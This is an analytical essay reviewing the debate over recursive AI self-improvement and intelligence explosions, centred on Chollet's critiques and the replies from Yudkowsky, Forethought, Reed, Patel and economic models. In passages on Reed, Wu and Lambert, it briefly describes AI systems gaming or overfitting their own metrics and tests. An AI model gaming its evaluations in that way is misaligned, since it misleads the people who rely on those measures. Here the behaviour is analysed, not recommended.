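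Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gave better evidence that people are specialized. People quickly find a route close to the shortest through a small set of points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are excellent at two-dimensional puzzles, much weaker in three dimensions, and nearly helpless in four. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) adds that Magnus Carlsen plays chess brilliantly for a human, but an ordinary computer program can easily beat him.

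So the third premise is true of people, but it gives little support to Chollet's conclusion. The tasks human minds are not specialized for are mostly ones that machines already do better than people or easily could, so the more specialized the human mind is, the more room machines have to surpass it. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea of general intelligence as firmly as Chollet did in 2017, but they want researchers to build AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, which would presumably include AI research.

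They also argue that a system with finite energy cannot be good at infinitely many tasks, because each task's share of the energy would shrink to nothing. That would follow if the tasks had nothing in common, but many tasks can share one method. Laplace's rule, for example, uses the same short formula for a coin with any of infinitely many possible biases.

The dispute broke out again in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun called human generality an illusion, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that brains are still general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. This argument is too weak to show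 that brains are general, since a cheap laptop is equally universal in theory. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people, with limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. But nearly all of those functions are noise, so this repeats the mistake about the theorem. An explosion depends on how many of the problems that actually arise a system can learn to solve, and how quickly.

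### "General" in a limited sense

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, then two years later presented ARC-AGI as a test of a general, human-like form of intelligence. The two statements can both be true on one reading, although the second looks like a reversal of the first.

In the 2019 paper, Chollet returned to the no free lunch theorem and made the same point as Yudkowsky. The theorem weights all possible problems equally, he wrote, but the tasks that matter in a universe with particular physical laws are not a uniform sample of those problems. He then compared intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the East African savanna, yet fit people climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. The same bodies would be useless on Venus. In his view, human minds are likewise "general" only in a limited sense, and generality is a spectrum.

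On this reading, the 2017 essay denied universal intelligence, which would work on any problem, while the later work measures how well a system learns across the range of problems people can face. Goldfeder and colleagues object that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction in terms, but in ordinary English "general" can have limits, as in "general store", which doesn't mean a store that stocks everything.

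However, this reconciliation undermines the original argument, because the no free lunch theorem has no bearing on whether AI can improve AI if "general" has Chollet's limited meaning. People do AI research, so it falls within the range of human-like problems. A machine that was general only in this limited sense could therefore do it too, and Good's argument requires nothing broader.

In the 2019 paper, Chollet went further and wrote that there is no *a priori* reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit. He said that people may build systems that generalize better than they do or over a wider range, and that such systems would have intelligence beyond that of humans. He could still maintain that progress toward them will be slow and will involve a whole society. But that claim needs separate support, because a mind's specialization for certain problems does not determine how much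 better at them it could become.

Chollet later compares intelligence to a ball that is already nearly round, which again implies an upper limit, but his own premise about specialization counts against this. Towell argues that the human mind is, at best, nearly optimal for the kinds of problems that evolution posed. People can consider only about seven things at once. Chollet answers that they can extend their memories with notebooks and computers. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to relate them to each other a few at a time. The shape of a protein depends on thousands of parts interacting at once, and DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted such shapes after scientists had failed for decades. AlphaFold is a narrow system, so it does not show that a machine can generally learn more efficiently than people, but it does show that human intelligence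 was far from optimal for some important problems.

### High IQs and chimpanzees

Chollet also used IQ to argue that better brains would not achieve much by themselves. If the brain were what limited achievement, he argued, people with very high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world. In the passage that Mind Matters quotes, he accepted that IQ correlates with success but said that the correlation breaks down at high IQs. He knew of no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 achieve more in their fields than people with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, reported 124. Chollet put the number of living people with IQs of 170 or more at roughly 50,000, and asked how many of them would solve a problem even a tenth as important as Watson's.

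In an interview excerpted by AI Podcast Clips, Chollet said that Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who came across a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. Chollet thinks many people today are just as gifted but never come across such a problem.

Some of this evidence is weak, because two famous scientists' scores cannot establish where a correlation stops, and the figure of 50,000 looks like an extrapolation from the bell curve rather than a count. Aaronson replied by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. These examples do not settle much either, because Chollet can say that all three also had good timing.

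The larger difficulty is applying findings about people to machines. Yudkowsky argued that human brains are all variations on one design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favor the combination strongly. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and the differences between individuals are comparatively small. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the usual size and did not run ten thousand times faster. AI developers may be able to make changes that large, and studying gifted people cannot show what the effects would be.

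IQ scores are also badly suited to the purpose because they rank people against other people. A score of 170 is very rare, but it doesn't measure how much more that person can do than someone who scores 130. The scores would be the same whether the human range covered most of what is possible or only a small part of it.

Yudkowsky uses a comparison with chimpanzees to argue that the limits of one species are a bad guide to what a different kind of mind can do. Even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, so an observer who had seen only chimpanzees might conclude that extra intelligence brings little extra power. But humans, their close relatives, have walked on the Moon.

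In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against placing minds on a single line from less to more intelligent, so AI may not stand to people as people stand to chimpanzees. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and sometimes to mix brilliant insights with errors that few people would make. Such an AI could write code far better than any person and still fail at another part of AI research.

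The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with more of Chollet's essay than Aaronson did. He accepted that intelligence alone rarely explains why someone changes history, and mentioned the sad story of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he observed that simulating average people, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate scientific discovery. The IQ argument does not address this possibility, because none of the simulated people has to be a genius. Barak's point is a harder challenge for Chollet now than in 2017, since he expects human-level AI soon and software is easy to copy.

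Chollet has a good answer to the chimpanzee comparison, though. The astronauts who reached the Moon depended on language, schools and centuries of recorded physics as well as brainpower. Chimpanzees have none of these, and children who grow up without human company do not reinvent them. People may have been able to build that culture only because their brains were already better. But the comparison cannot show how much of the gap a better brain would produce by itself, and Chollet next argues that most of it comes from culture.

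## Environment and culture as limits on self-improvement

Chollet's 2017 essay conflates two claims that call for different answers. The claim about culture is that most of what people can do comes from language, schools, tools and recorded knowledge, so no single mind gets far ahead of its civilization. The claim about environment is that a mind can learn only as fast as it meets problems and finds out whether its answers worked. A good library could give a self-improving AI much of what culture provides, but it would do little to speed up feedback from the environment, because it doesn't contain the results of experiments nobody has run. Such an AI could therefore escape the cultural limit and still face the environmental one.

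### Feral children and the person born 10,000 years ago

Chollet first cited children who grew up without human company as evidence about culture. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in his MIRI reply, Chollet wrote that they "become effectively animals" and cannot learn language even after they return to society. He then imagined a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. That person had a modern brain but could do almost nothing that a modern education makes possible. Chollet concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary person.

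Yudkowsky answered the first example by comparing it with eyesight. Children also need light for their vision to develop normally, but that does not mean the light contains the knowledge of how to see. Light was reliably present as the visual system evolved, so there was no selection pressure for one that could develop in the dark. If one childhood in ten had passed in total darkness, he thought, the retina might have evolved to send the brain made-up shapes to practice on. Human company is just as dependable as light, and a brain that needs it may still contain most of the machinery of thought. Engineers can also build things that evolution never produced, such as wheels in place of limbs.

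This is a good answer about the feral children, but not about the person born 10,000 years ago, who had a normal childhood among adults. Another of Yudkowsky's own examples supports Chollet here. Yudkowsky remarked that somebody in 1517 could look at the design of an air conditioner and not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017 but lacked five centuries of physics.

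Yudkowsky's better reply was about speed. Chollet had said there was no sign that people's surroundings now offer more opportunities than their minds can use. Yudkowsky asked whether that meant technology would be no more advanced in a hundred years. Presumably it will be, because each advance makes the next one possible, and a more powerful mind might then go through the sequence much faster. How much faster depends partly on the environment, because some of the time each advance takes is spent building instruments and waiting for results rather than thinking.

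An AI built in 2030 would also differ from the prehistoric genius in having been trained on most of what people have written. It would start with existing human culture, so Chollet needs some further reason why it could not add to that culture quickly.

### Externalized intelligence

Another of Chollet's reasons was that people do most of their thinking outside their heads. In *François Chollet*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that anyone who writes down notes or a computer program is externalizing part of their intelligence, and that books, computers, institutions and other people hold much more of it. He described civilization as a problem-solving system that runs on a network of brains and these external resources. In his view, individuals can solve only fairly narrow problems, while science, which he called superhuman, can solve much larger ones.

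In his 2017 essay, Chollet called the brain a module in a much bigger cognitive system and predicted that civilization as a whole would create superhuman AI, over a very long time. On this view, better brains would be a modest improvement to one module. He even wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

MIRI's page gives three replies to this. The first is that a single system can sometimes go well beyond what civilization has achieved on a problem, as IBM's Deep Blue did at chess. The second is that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a match against thousands of people who coordinated their moves through an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this to mean that human brains combine badly, probably because speech is such a slow way of connecting them. In the third, he imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times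 faster but who could not speed up experiments in the outside world. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster rather than 1,000 times. If brains were no bottleneck at all, the rate of progress would not change.

The chess match is weak evidence about building AI. A crowd has to agree on a single move each turn, and one excellent player may well choose better moves than a group. Making an AI model divides into thousands of jobs, from designing chips to cleaning data, and no individual could learn them all in a lifetime. The thought experiment about fast researchers is more convincing because it keeps the division of labor and only speeds everyone up. The figure of 50 is only a guess, but Chollet's claim fails if the true figure is noticeably above 1.

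The claim that civilization builds AI would also remain true during an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems do 99 percent of the research and people do the rest. Civilization would still be building AI, but most of its members would be AI systems working day and night at computer speed. Chollet's description of the process could therefore be entirely right without implying anything about its speed. To conclude that progress will be slow, he has to show that people, or something else that is slow, will continue to hold up the AI systems.

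### Three days of Go

Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. People have accumulated a great deal of knowledge about Go over many centuries. Future masters start learning it from stronger players as children, and even the most talented person could not reinvent it alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind's original AlphaGo started with a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and was far better than any human after three days.

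Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against both of Chollet's claims. It needed no culture, and it gained its experience in three days rather than three decades. He argued that proving a mind needs some experience does not prove it needs enough to slow it down. He added that human civilization had also taught itself by something like self-play, since it had no aliens to learn from. He saw no reason why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass human knowledge of science as AlphaGo Zero had surpassed human knowledge of Go.

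The result is much better evidence about culture than about environment. In those three days AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games, which would take a person about 560 years at an hour per game without sleep. The program did need a vast amount of experience, but it got it quickly because a computer can play both sides of a Go game in very little time.

A computer can learn Go from practice games for two reasons. It can hold the rules perfectly, so a practice game is the same as a real one, and the rules determine who won. Most work has neither feature. A company testing a new way of charging customers has no exact copy of them to practice on. It has to change its prices and wait months, and even then it may not know whether sales fell because of the new prices or because a competitor did well.

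Some intellectual work is closer to Go, because an AI can check its results automatically. It can use a proof checker to find out at once whether a proof is correct, and it can run a program against tests. When Fridman brought up AlphaGo and asked whether ability could grow explosively at one kind of task, Chollet replied that within a specific field it was "probably possible to some extent". That concession matters a good deal if AI research is one of those fields.

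### Problems that only the world can supply

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) is the fullest current statement of the environment claim. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed does not dispute that AI could come to automate AI research, but he denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow, because he thinks an AI confined to a datacenter would keep improving at its own tests without getting much better at anything else.

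He starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they have practiced, which he thinks explains why their abilities are so uneven. He cites Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments for AI. According to the company, an engineer spends a week building each environment to correct a single failure. A laboratory that wants AI to be good at everything would need practice problems for everything, and some way to tell good answers from bad.

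Reed argues that for most jobs, the data needed to train an AI does not exist. The internet is full of descriptions of work and advice about it, but has few step-by-step records of people doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the program itself. In other fields, training a language model is like training AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, on chess commentary instead of chess games. More efficient learning would not solve this, because a learner that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some. For example, Reed doubts that any AI company has data that would settle which of several drone designs would best help Ukraine's war effort. He thinks a better design would require advice from soldiers at the front and prototypes that crash.

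Reed gives two reasons why simulation cannot fill the gap. First, the AI would not know if its simulation was any good. Even in programming, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Second, some of the information does not exist yet. Customers show what they want by how they respond to a product, so nobody can collect the data before there is a product. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He makes elaborate plans weeks ahead, but the other players usually ruin them within minutes.

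The argument about markets is right, but it applies to people as well. No entrepreneur knows in advance what customers will want. The good ones guess better and learn more from the first few sales. An AI might do both much better than any of them, but it would still have to wait for those sales. Reed has shown that there is a minimum delay, and its length probably varies enormously between, say, advertising and medicine.

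Reed's argument is weakest about AI research itself. In a footnote he makes an exception for coding, and for some legal and marketing work, because AI companies can be their own customers there. They are also their own customers for AI research, since they run the experiments on their own machines and can test a new training method by training a model with it. An isolated laboratory might therefore improve very quickly at making AI while remaining mediocre at drones and drug trials. Reed and his critics disagree mainly about whether that imbalance would last.

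### Learning methods that transfer

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, makes the strongest case that this limit would not last. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train a network to master either game. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. So the AI researchers in the datacenter would have to find a method that can learn a new job from as little experience as a person needs, and then get that experience, but they would not have to practice every job in the economy.

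AI might not take long to gain experience in an occupation. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in that occupation.

Reed had anticipated part of this. He asked how the AI researchers could tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on, and pointed out that evolution had such a set. Forethought draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet it also works for algebra. AI companies could deliberately test for transfer by developing a method on some digital tasks and trying it on very different ones, such as an online role-playing game or a government's antiquated computer system.

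Both are right about evolution, which shaped human brains in the real world over a very long time but never selected them for accounting. I think Forethought has the stronger argument only if a wide range of digital tasks can substitute for the variety of the physical world. We can't settle that by looking at human evolution, because it involved no digital tasks.

The estimate of four months has a different weakness. Recordings of what people do at work could bring an AI up to roughly human level, but they do not show what would have happened if somebody had tried something else. An AI would need to run its own trials to become much better than the best people at a job that depends on how the world responds. Forethought also acknowledges that many companies refuse to let AI developers train on their data. It expects money, shares or exclusive arrangements to overcome most of that resistance,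 and guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion inside the laboratories. Even if this took five years, it would be much faster than the ordinary pace of progress.

Forethought also identifies a form of the culture claim that applies to AI. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. When an AI invents a replacement, no such literature will exist, and the AI may be worse at using its own invention than it was at using the transformer. Similarly, developers now improve training data largely by drawing on what human experts know. To improve beyond the best experts, AI will have to produce better examples than any it has seen.

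Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion without preventing progress from accelerating. Its reasoning is that the handicap should be about the same at each stage. Take the laboratory whose successive generations of AI need twelve, six and three months:

| Handicap | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Each step takes 50% longer | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
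| 1.5 times as long, then 3 times, then 6 times | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

In the second row, progress still accelerates, but later. In the third, the handicap doubles each time, which cancels the acceleration. Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth. The handicap might grow as AI research moves further from anything people have written about, or it might shrink as later systems learn more from fewer examples. Forethought expects it to shrink, and would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident about the stage before the explosion, because a shortage of suitable data could considerably delay the automation of AI research.

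### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Chollet in 2024, has held views on both sides of this argument. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he complained that language models do not get better at a job by doing it. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, so that no one ever learns to play. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work as readily as a person does.

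But he also thought that if AI could learn that way, copies of one system would work in different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. It might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms. Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". His argument shares Reed's premise that AI has to learn from the real world but leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, because in Patel's version that learning drives the explosion.

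In a comment under the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long. A run of that size would be enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning, if AI could learn as efficiently as people while using the same amount of computing per lifetime. The AI would also need 3,000 lifetimes' worth of useful experience, and Patel's scattered copies are one way to gather it.

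By the end of the year, Patel was more cautious about how much AIs would gain by pooling what they learned. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described agents that bring their lessons back to a central "hive mind" model, an idea he credited to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing the others had missed. He also thought it very implausible that automated AI researchers without a child's learning abilities would discover how to learn from experience.

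Eleven months later he had largely abandoned that last objection. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that his view had changed over the previous three months, and that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away. He now expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower standard than far surpassing them, though he expects AI to pass them soon afterward.

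Patel changed his mind because of mathematics, where AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions, without showing much ability to ask deep questions of its own. That is a shortcoming in mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts at least as much as proofs. Patel argues that it matters much less in AI research, where laboratories mainly want to know whether a method works. He repeats the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's claim that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. AI systems with broad knowledge of the literature that keep trying new combinations of existing ideas might find many similar inventions.

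Patel still thinks current models learn badly on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. But he now believes that AI does not need to be good at ordinary jobs to be good at AI research, and that this research will then fix its weakness at learning on the job. He imagines one year bringing as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

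One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objected that climbing a metric requires somebody to define it first, and that doing this in a way AI cannot game is most of the work of building AGI. This is Reed's worry about Goodhart's law again. Patel answered with a list of measures that he considers hard to fake:

- how well a model predicts text that it has not seen;
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game;
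- whether a model that knows only what people had written by 1700 can work out general relativity;
- how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

He also argued that better learning methods tend to be general, citing reasoning models, which started with high school mathematics and simple coding and are now useful for many other tasks.

The second measure on his list has already been tested to some extent. In ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's Astra learned small unfamiliar games in about half as many moves as a typical person, yet its score on a broad index of abilities did not rise. The games are simple, so the test is limited, but Wu would have predicted the result. A laboratory that used all four measures would be harder to fool than one that relied on a single test, but it still couldn't learn from them whether a drone will survive at the front.

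Patel's other answer was about where better training data comes from. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvements in data came from filtering text better and from generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in anything else, so automated researchers presumably could too. This is a fair reply to Wu, but filtering only selects the best of what people have already written. The reply therefore gives more support to Patel's forecast that AI will match the best experts than to his expectation that it will then surpass them.

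### A civilization of copies

Chollet himself has described something very like Patel's explosion. In the August 2025 conversation where he shortened his forecast for human-level AI, he talked about millions of AIs that learn in parallel and share every lesson. Patel said this sounded like the singularity, the popular name for runaway technological change. Chollet answered that human and physical bottlenecks would still hold progress back.

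That defense differs from Chollet's 2017 essay, which relied heavily on the claim that an individual mind is small next to civilization. Millions of AIs that pool everything they learn are not an individual mind in the relevant sense. They have the division of labor and shared knowledge that Chollet credited for human achievement, so his account of where intelligence comes from implies that they should be formidable.

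AI systems would in some ways have a better culture than people do. Every person has to spend twenty years or more learning what others already know, and Yudkowsky noted in 2017 that people cannot copy and paste knowledge into a newborn. AI developers can copy a trained system very quickly. If a thousand copies each spent a week on a different problem and then shared everything, each could begin the following week with about nineteen years of combined experience. Much of that experience would overlap, as with Patel's consultants, and the real gain might be a small fraction of the total. Sharing knowledge this way would still be far quicker than publishing papers and training graduate students.

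Present systems cannot share in this way. They can leave each other written notes, which have the same drawback as Patel's saxophone lessons, or developers can train a new model on what the copies have done, which takes time and can go wrong. But Chollet was describing the abilities of human-level AI, so he can hardly rely on the limits of present systems. If he is right about sharing, the cultural limit on AI mostly disappears. Forethought's problem that new ideas arrive without a literature would remain, but AIs would not need much of a literature if they really learned as efficiently as people do.

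The environmental limit is harder to remove, because copies help only with work that can be done in parallel. If a drug takes five years to show its effect, a million copies can design better trials and run more of them at once, but they will still wait five years for the results. Similarly, if each of ten month-long experiments depends on the result of the one before, the series takes ten months regardless of the number of copies. Copies might reduce the number of experiments from ten to three by choosing them more cleverly, but each experiment would still take a month.

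The physical half of Chollet's answer to Patel is sound in principle. It is strong for medicine but weaker for software, where many experiments finish within hours.

The limit that depends on people is less secure, since they can decide to step aside. Chollet's own lab, Ndea, hopes they will, at least in research. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of a Y Combinator interview, reports that Ndea favors recursive self-improvement over sheer scale and aims to take people out of the improvement loop. It says Chollet also advises young researchers to look for methods that keep improving without constant work by human engineers. The summary puts the chance that Ndea's approach succeeds at around 10 to 15 percent.

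Chollet's 2017 essay and Ndea's goal do not outright contradict each other. Chollet may have meant the people outside the laboratory who have to adopt, approve and pay for new systems, and Ndea could automate all its research without speeding up any of that. But Chollet expected progress in AI itself to remain slow, partly because it would involve "countless humans, over timescales we can barely comprehend", whereas Ndea is trying to build a system whose improvement involves hardly any humans.

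If Ndea succeeded, it would also weaken the environmental limit. Its symbolic models are supposed to need much less training data than today's networks, and a system that learns more from each experience doesn't have to wait for as many. According to the summary, the very short program that Chollet imagines at the core of an AGI would work on a large store of knowledge. That store would be culture in his sense, and developers could copy it along with the code. The main limit left in his argument would be the physical bottleneck, which for AI research is mostly the computing power to run experiments.

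## When self-improvement accelerates and when it stalls

In 2017 Chollet wrote that self-improving systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that climbs and then flattens. His two main reasons, in passages that MIRI quotes, were that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck, and that success provokes resistance, as when an expanding empire drives its neighbors into an alliance. His main example was science, which he considered perhaps the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI.

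### Exponential effort and steady science

Chollet had made the argument about science five years earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He estimated that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, but judged that physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He attributed this to discoveries getting harder, which cancels out the growing effort. Counts of published papers do not refute him because, as he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, they mostly track how many people work in science.

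Better data exist for computer chips. Thorstad cites a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which compared research effort with results in several industries. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. Drug research has also become less productive, falling from over forty approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

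Chollet is right that discoveries get harder, but the chip industry's output grew exponentially rather than linearly. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022.

Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries is a reasonable impression but cannot show which kind of curve physics follows.

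Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor at each step, and Yudkowsky replied that world GDP is an obvious counterexample. He thought the economy keeps growing because people find ways around bottlenecks, which is why it did not run out of wheat in the year 1200. Over very long periods, growth has been faster than exponential. The economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate had risen over the past million years, roughly in proportion to population.

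Later events favor Chollet, though. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that fitted population growth to a hyperbola, a curve that in this case reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations expects the population to plateau at around 11 billion by 2100. The record therefore contradicts "linear" but is consistent with "sigmoidal", since rapid growth can last for centuries and still end.

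An intelligence explosion normally requires the growth rate itself to rise, so steady exponential growth would not usually be enough. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years.

### AI labor against harder problems

Economists have a standard formula for this, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion after the economist Charles Jones:

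> growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. R is research effort and θ is a constant. The other two symbols stand for opposing forces:

- λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, for instance, 10,000 researchers make progress only 100 times as fast as one.
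- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

If the researchers are people and their number stays the same, any β above zero makes growth slow down. But if AI does the research, better software means more research from the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year:

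| λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less time | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | the same time | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 23% more time | 30 years |

Economists usually keep λ at 1 or below, but the change from one doubling to the next depends only on the gap between λ and β. A λ of 0.9 and a β of 0.7 would also give 13 percent.

Ten doublings give roughly a thousandfold improvement, which takes almost six years even in the accelerating case. The starting speed matters as much as the acceleration. If the arrival of AI researchers cut the first doubling from a year to a month, the accelerating case would reach a thousandfold improvement in about six months, and the decelerating case in two and a half years. Even if Chollet is right that self-improvement slows down, a very large change could still happen within a few years.

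The formula also provides a check on the model behind his 2012 essay. He imagined a new field with a hundred possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and make the best discoveries they can with it. In his simulation, the first researcher achieved an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. He called this decline exponential and concluded that exponentially growing resources would yield linear progress.

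In an exponential decline, the figures would fall by the same percentage each time, but these fall by 61 percent and then by 21 percent. They are much closer to the 801, 332 and 255 that would result if total impact grew with the square root of total effort. Under that rule, when effort grows exponentially, impact does too, at half the rate of effort, until the pool of discoveries runs low. His simulation therefore contradicts what he said about human science.

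The square-root rule gives more support to what Chollet now says about AI. If impact stands for the quality of AI software, the rule corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2. An AI that did its own research on a fixed stock of chips would then improve by the same amount every year, which is the linear progress he expects. (In 2012 he went further and predicted that such an AI would stagnate.) But this result depends on β being twice as large as λ, and that ratio came from random numbers he chose because, he wrote, he had no data.

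Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical data. Erdil and colleagues explain that when research effort and output both grow steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty-one times, so the ratio is about 5.

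This complicates Thorstad's argument, which uses chips as a leading example of declining research productivity. Productivity did decline, but with a ratio of 5, the loop would have accelerated if the chips had been doing the research. Real chipmaking is less simple, because doubling a chip's transistors does not double the research it can do, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Still, an argument that self-improvement stalls has to show that ideas get harder to find faster than the growing supply of AI labor can make up for.

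For AI software, the ratio is close to the dividing line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year and that research effort roughly triples too, which makes the ratio 1. Other published estimates of software progress at the largest scales range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, these estimates would put the ratio between 0.8 and 2.1.

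Erdil and colleagues give reasons to distrust all such figures. Nobody is sure which inputs to count, and often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Progress also comes in jumps. The chess engine Stockfish had improved gradually for years before its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

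### Work that does not speed up

So far the model has assumed that AI can do all of the research. Suppose instead that AI does 80 percent of the work 1,000 times faster and the other 20 percent does not speed up. A project that took 100 days now takes 0.08 days for the first part and 20 for the second, so it finishes about 5 times faster. Making the AI a million times faster would hardly help. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it is the best mathematical support for Chollet's claim about bottlenecks.

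The ceiling is firm only while the share of tasks that only people can do stays at 20 percent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models that share as shrinking. In its model, each 1 percent improvement in technology raises the research that AI does per unit of computing power by η percent and cuts the human-only share by μ percent. If that share fell from 20 percent to 10 and then to 5, the ceiling would rise from 5 times to 10 and then to 20. The bottleneck would hold only if AI had trouble taking over the last human tasks.

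Cunningham and colleagues think AI's uneven abilities will probably produce "growth spurts" that run out. Suppose an AI system depends on two programs that each use half of its computing power. If AI cuts one program's computing needs to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, the system becomes only about twice as efficient. Some programs also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing a new kind of model.

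Lambert draws on his experience of training language models to make a similar case. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that AI will automate engineering and much routine research, and that systems good enough to replace most remote workers could arrive. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential anyway, because of three kinds of friction:

- AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together. During his doctorate, enthusiasts promised that a field called AutoML would find model designs automatically, and it never changed his job.
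- Extra agents add less and less. A researcher can direct three or four, some can direct thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.
- People still decide who gets the computing power, and they will not hand billions of dollars' worth of it to an AI to use entirely alone.

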